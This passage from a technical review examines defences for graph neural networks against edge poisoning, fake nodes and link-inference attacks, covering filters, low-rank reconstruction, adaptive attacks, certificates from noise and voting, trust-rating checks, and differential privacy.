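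The filter needs node features, as *DefenseVGAE* (2020) points out, so it cannot protect a network such as PolBlogs, which has none. The owner of such a network could compare the nodes' neighbours instead, but that would delete genuine bridges. In the six-node graph, nodes 3 and 4 have no neighbour in common, so a filter based on neighbours would remove the only link between the two triangles.

An attacker who adds fake nodes also chooses their features, and can make these similar to the features of neighbouring nodes. *GANI* (2022) proposes an attack with fake nodes and tests it on a GCN with the Jaccard filter, which was 83.6 per cent accurate on clean Cora. The new attack lowered this accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, while five earlier attacks lowered it by at most 2.

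Low-rank reconstruction needs only the graph's edges. In the defence that Entezari and colleagues proposed in 2020, the owner computes the singular value decomposition of the adjacency matrix, keeps the patterns with the largest singular values and trains a GCN on the matrix rebuilt from them. Entezari and colleagues had noticed that Nettack's changes appeared mainly in the patterns with small singular values. A community of many nodes creates a pattern with a large singular value, while a few false links between distant nodes mostly affect patterns with small ones.

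How much this defence distorts a clean graph depends on how many patterns the owner keeps. On the clean six-node graph, a reconstruction from three patterns gives every real link a weight of at least 0.55 and every absent link a weight of at most 0.05. A reconstruction from one pattern gives the real link 1-2 a weight of only 0.30 and the absent link 1-4 a weight of 0.43. *DefenseVGAE* found that this defence did not always perform well on clean data from real networks.

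Low-rank reconstruction may add little protection for DeepWalk. DeepWalk already keeps only the strongest patterns of its own matrix, and Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack still harmed it.

### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers usually test such defences against edges chosen to attack an ordinary GCN. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) instead gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, the data and the defence. They categorised 49 published defences and attacked seven well-known ones, including the Jaccard filter and low-rank reconstruction.

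It took about half an hour to defeat the Jaccard filter with a first version of the attack, which restricts the search to edges that the filter would keep. Low-rank reconstruction took about three days because its gradients are very unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the reconstruction, during the attack only, with a simpler formula that weights each candidate edge by how well it fits the strong patterns. The attack then favoured edges that would survive the reconstruction, many of which linked to high-degree nodes. With a budget of 2 per cent of the edges, it lowered the defended GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to below 24 per cent.

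The defences were compared over many attack budgets by how far their accuracy stayed above that of a network that ignores edges. For attacks on single nodes, the measure was the share of targets still classified correctly. These scores were about 40 per cent lower on average when the attacker adapted to the defence. Under attacks on the whole graph, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN tuned with the same care.

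These results describe the worst case, which does not apply to an attacker who has only the data. Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model, so tests with attacks not adapted to the defence remain relevant to security. An owner who keeps the defence secret may well get much of its advertised benefit.

Keeping a defence secret protects less when the defence is easy to guess. An attacker who can read the node features could avoid links between very dissimilar nodes in case the owner filters them out. Edges chosen to defeat one defence sometimes harmed others too, especially edges chosen to defeat ProGNN, which learns a cleaned graph and a GCN together. But the attack adapted to the model was the strongest in 15 of 16 comparisons, so an attacker who guesses the wrong defence will usually do less damage.

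### Guarantees from random noise

A certificate is a proof that a result will stay the same after any change within a stated budget. It holds whether the attacker knows everything or has only the data. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) give one for community detection in *Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing*. Such a certificate could protect an analyst against a group that uses DICE to hide.

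The analyst starts with a set of nodes and asks whether they all belong to the same community. The method then has four steps:

1. Make a noisy copy of the graph by going through the pairs of nodes and flipping each one with probability $1-\beta$, so that a linked pair becomes unlinked or the reverse.
2. Run the detection algorithm on the copy and record whether it puts the chosen nodes together. Repeat this for many copies and take the more common answer.
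3. From the share of copies that gave this answer, calculate a lower bound $p$ on its true probability.
4. Find the largest number of edge flips that could not push this probability down to one half, even if the flips were the worst possible.

Jia and colleagues used $\beta=0.7$, 10,000 copies and a confidence level of 99.9 per cent. The proof works because one flip by the attacker changes the chance of any particular noisy copy by a factor of at most $\beta/(1-\beta)$, which is 7/3 here. For a single flip, the worst case leaves the common answer with probability

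$$(1-\beta)+(p-\beta)\,\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

when $p$ is at least $\beta$. This exceeds one half if $p$ is above 0.786. The same reasoning requires $p$ above 0.90 for two flips and above 0.944 for four. Even if all 10,000 copies agreed, these settings could certify at most 14 flips.

The certificate works with any detection algorithm, and Jia and colleagues prove that certifying more flips with this noise requires assumptions about the algorithm. Less noise makes the answers more accurate but lowers the number of flips the method can certify. The method also answers a question about only one set of nodes at a time, and how to turn these answers into a full division of the graph is an open problem.

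The noise is severe for a sparse graph. One test network of co-authors has 317,080 nodes and about a million links. Flipping 30 per cent of its node pairs would add about 15 billion false links. In the tests, the attacker could change only links among 100 randomly chosen nodes, and the noise presumably covered only those 4,950 pairs. If so, the guarantee fails against an attacker who can change a link anywhere else.

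### Guarantees from voting

For node labels, the main approach since 2025 has been to split the graph and take a vote. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* assigns each edge to one of $S$ smaller graphs with a fixed rule that depends only on the identities of the two nodes. The owner trains a separate network on each smaller graph and gives every node the label with the most votes. An added or deleted edge affects only one of the smaller graphs, so it can change only one vote. If the winning label has $n_a$ votes and the runner-up has $n_b$, the result stays the same for any number of changed edges up to

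$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_a-n_b-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With 50 networks and a vote of 35 to 15, for example, the attacker would have to change more than 10 edges.

A fake node with many links could change many votes under this rule. A second version therefore treats each link as two one-way links and puts all the links leaving a node into the same smaller graph. A fake node then changes one vote, however many links it has, while a changed link between existing nodes can change two votes.

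With 50 networks, the vote can tolerate at most 25 changes. The loss of accuracy on clean data was modest in most tests. A GCN's accuracy fell from 73 to 68 per cent on Cora-ML and stayed at 81 per cent on a network of Amazon products.

These guarantees are less impressive when node features are informative. A network that ignores edges is immune to every change in them, so a certificate is useful only if its certified accuracy, the share of nodes with a correct and guaranteed label, exceeds that network's accuracy. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, ran the 2025 method with 60 smaller graphs and found that its certified accuracy was below this baseline on every dataset. Dividing Cora-ML's edges into 60 parts leaves only 133 in each, so in any given part most papers have no links.

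Their own method, ST-GPA, fills in the missing structure. In each part, the owner trains a network on the few real edges and uses it to predict every node's label. The owner then adds edges between nodes whose predicted labels match with high confidence, and trains a second network on the result. This made it possible to use 800 parts, which raises the theoretical limit to 400 changed edges. The vote margin would be wide enough to reach that limit for only a few nodes.

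Each part of Cora-ML then contains about ten real edges and up to 160,000 invented ones, so the predictions depend mostly on features and labels. That is probably why the vote is so hard to disturb, but it also limits how much the real edges can contribute. The vote's clean accuracy was about 76 per cent, apparently on Cora-ML, where the network without edges scored 74 per cent. ST-GPA also assumes that linked nodes usually share a label. On synthetic graphs, it began to help once 60 per cent of edges joined nodes of the same class.

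Splitting the labels, instead of the edges, among the parts protects against an attacker who changes labels. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) cites a finding that changing one label can lower a GCN's accuracy by more than 17 per cent on a small version of Cora-ML. It offers a different kind of certificate, which calculates the exact worst case using a mathematical description of how very wide networks train. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues use the same description in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) to certify networks against poisoned node features, including backdoors.

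| Certificate | What the attacker may change | Largest budget | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, default settings | Edges among pairs covered by the noise | 14 edges | Whether the chosen nodes share a community |
| *Deterministic Certification*, 50 parts | Edges, nodes and features | 25 changes | A node's label |
| ST-GPA, 800 parts | Edges | 400 edges | A node's label |
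| ST-GPA, 80 parts | Training labels | 40 labels | A node's label |

The budgets in the table are upper limits, and most nodes have smaller ones. The exact certificate for labels has no fixed limit, but it is practical only for small problems. With two classes and a few dozen labels on Cora-ML, it guaranteed 68.7 per cent of predictions against an attacker who could change 5 per cent of the labels, and 32.6 per cent against one who could change 10 per cent. ST-GPA scored 66.5 and 36.2 per cent.

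A budget of 25 edges is 0.3 per cent of the edges in Cora-ML, far below the 5 per cent used in many attacks on whole graphs. It would still cover most attacks on a single node, which often need only a few edge flips. But none of these certificates covers the embedding. An owner who publishes vectors cannot take a vote among 800 sets of them, and a guaranteed label for one task does not extend to other tasks that use the same vectors.

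### Checking users against each other

In systems with local differential privacy, the server receives only noisy features, not the clean ones that a Jaccard filter needs. The fake accounts in *Devil's Hand* exploited this. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-But-Verify*, propose a defence, called VERITAS, that asks users to rate one another. Each user gives every other user a score from 1 to 5 for how much they trust them, or 0 if they are not linked. The user's device sometimes replaces a score with a random one, and the server then makes three checks on each pair:

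- Both users must report a link. Otherwise, the server ignores it.
- The link's strength is the lower of the two trust scores, so a fake account can't raise it by claiming high trust.
- The server reduces the strength further if the two scores differ widely.

The server also gives each user a suspicion score, the average difference between the trust they give and the trust they receive. A fake account that gives everyone a 5 and receives only 1s would score nearly 4, while an honest user should score about 0. The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would make fake accounts' scores negative. The server removes users whose score is above a threshold, then reduces the remaining noise and trains a graph network.

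The table shows classification accuracy in per cent on a poisoned graph, without and with the defence. In the default setting, 1 per cent of the nodes were fake, or about 27 on Cora.

| Network | GraphSAGE | GraphSAGE with VERITAS | GAT | GAT with VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 69.2 | 75.7 | 67.4 | 71.8 |
| Citeseer | 67.6 | 72.9 | 65.1 | 70.3 |
| LastFM | 72.4 | 76.3 | 69.6 | 75.2 |
| Twitch | 72.7 | 76.9 | 70.1 | 75.4 |

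Gains of 4 to 6.5 points are useful, but some of the improvement comes from the noise reduction, which would probably help on a clean graph too. When He, Sun and colleagues left out one stage at a time, accuracy fell most without the stage that removes suspicious users.

The noise should make suspicious users harder to find than the theory implies. With the default settings, a score of 0 becomes positive 3.3 per cent of the time. On Cora, a user with four real neighbours would have about 170 apparent ones, because the average includes anyone who seems to report a link in either direction. A fake account's expected score would fall from nearly 4 to about 0.1. The tested program presumably averaged over fewer users, since removing suspicious users clearly helped.

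He, Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the protocol, but they did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. A fake account could give everyone a 1, the same score it expects to receive. Its suspicion score would then be about 0, and its links would survive because the server keeps any link with a strength above zero. The defence also depends on honest users giving fake accounts low scores, even though some of those users accepted the fake accounts' friend requests.

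### Adding noise to the vectors

An owner who wants to share vectors without exposing links can add random noise to the vectors. *Finding MNEMON* tested this on GCN vectors for Cora by adding Laplace noise to every number. The scale of the noise is its average absolute value. The table compares how well the attack recovered links with how useful the vectors were to an honest analyst, measured by the average precision of link prediction.

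| Scale of the noise | F1 of the attack | Precision of link prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.881 |
| 0.1 | 0.401 | 0.868 |
| 0.2 | 0.088 | 0.761 |

The smaller amount of noise barely affected the analyst's results but left most of the leak in place. Doubling it nearly stopped the attack and lowered the analyst's precision by 12 points. An owner would need to tune the scale for each set of vectors, because noise at a scale of 0.2 distorts small values much more than large ones.

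The result at 0.2 may be too optimistic because the attacker had not adapted to the noise, the same flaw that Mujkanovic and colleagues found in tests of other defences. The noisy vectors still predicted links with a precision of 0.761, so they contained information about links that a better attack might extract. An owner who releases several noisy copies of the same vectors also weakens the protection. Averaging four copies with noise of scale 0.2 leaves about as much noise as a single copy with noise of scale 0.1.

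Using fewer dimensions hardly protected the graph. MNEMON recovered links about equally well from embeddings with different numbers of dimensions for all four embedding methods, apart from a slight drop for DeepWalk on Cora and Citeseer.

### Differential privacy for links

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. A randomised method $\mathcal M$ has edge-level differential privacy if, for any two graphs $G$ and $G'$ that differ in one link and any set $\mathcal S$ of possible outputs,

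$$\Pr[\mathcal M(G)\in\mathcal S]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal M(G')\in\mathcal S].$$

Suppose an attacker already knows every other link in the graph and gives the remaining one a 50% chance of existing. With $\epsilon=1$, the released vectors can raise the odds to at most 2.7 to 1. With $\epsilon=5$, the limit is 148 to 1, which is hardly any protection. The guarantee covers only what a single link adds. Vectors that reveal community membership can still help an attacker guess links, because members of a community are often linked.

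The noise in the MNEMON test has no such guarantee. To get one from Laplace noise, the owner has to find the most that one link can change the table of vectors, adding up the sizes of the changes in every number. Dividing that total by $\epsilon$ gives the scale of the noise. For Cora, the table had 2,708 rows of 256 numbers. A scale of 0.2 would give $\epsilon=1$ only if one link could never change these 693,248 numbers by more than 0.2 in total, which is very unlikely when the owner retrains the network.

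Users can also add noise to their lists of links before anyone computes an embedding. The guarantee then also holds for any vectors computed from the noisy lists, whatever the method. In randomised response, a standard way to do this, the user's device reports each entry correctly with probability $e^{\epsilon}/(e^{\epsilon}+1)$ and otherwise flips it.

This protection badly distorts a sparse graph because almost every entry is a zero that might flip, adding a false link. With $\epsilon=5$, the report for a Cora paper with about four real links would include about 18 false ones. With $\epsilon=1$, it would include more than 700. Requiring both endpoints to report a link, as VERITAS does, removes most of the false ones. With VERITAS's default settings, about three false links would remain for every four real ones, so the embedding method would still receive a badly distorted graph.

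Asking both sides also weakens the guarantee, because the server gets two reports about every link. He, Sun and colleagues set $\epsilon=5$ for each user's list, so the two reports together can multiply the odds of a link by up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. By that measure, the links in the tests had very little formal protection.

Stronger privacy also made the fake accounts in *Devil's Hand* more harmful, so an owner who adds noise for privacy may need a separate defence against false data.

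### Retraining after a user is deleted

To prevent the leak that Ellers and colleagues found, a company has to erase the deleted user's influence on everyone else's vectors. For DeepWalk, that means removing the user from the graph, sampling new walks and retraining from random vectors. If the company starts from the old vectors, some of the deleted user's influence may remain. With a GCN, recomputing the vectors on the smaller graph is not enough, because the stored weights were trained on a graph that included the user.

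Retraining protects the user only if nobody keeps the old vectors. A business partner who has both the old and the new vectors can compare them, which is the first step in the attack by Ellers and colleagues. A company that shares vectors would therefore also have to make its partners delete their old copies.

Retraining everything after each deletion takes a lot of computation for a large network. Splitting the graph, as the voting certificates do, could reduce the work. If each link belongs to only one of 50 smaller graphs, the owner has to retrain at most four of the 50 trained networks after deleting an unlabelled user with four links. Deleting a user whose label helped to train the networks would affect all 50, unless the owner had split the labels too.
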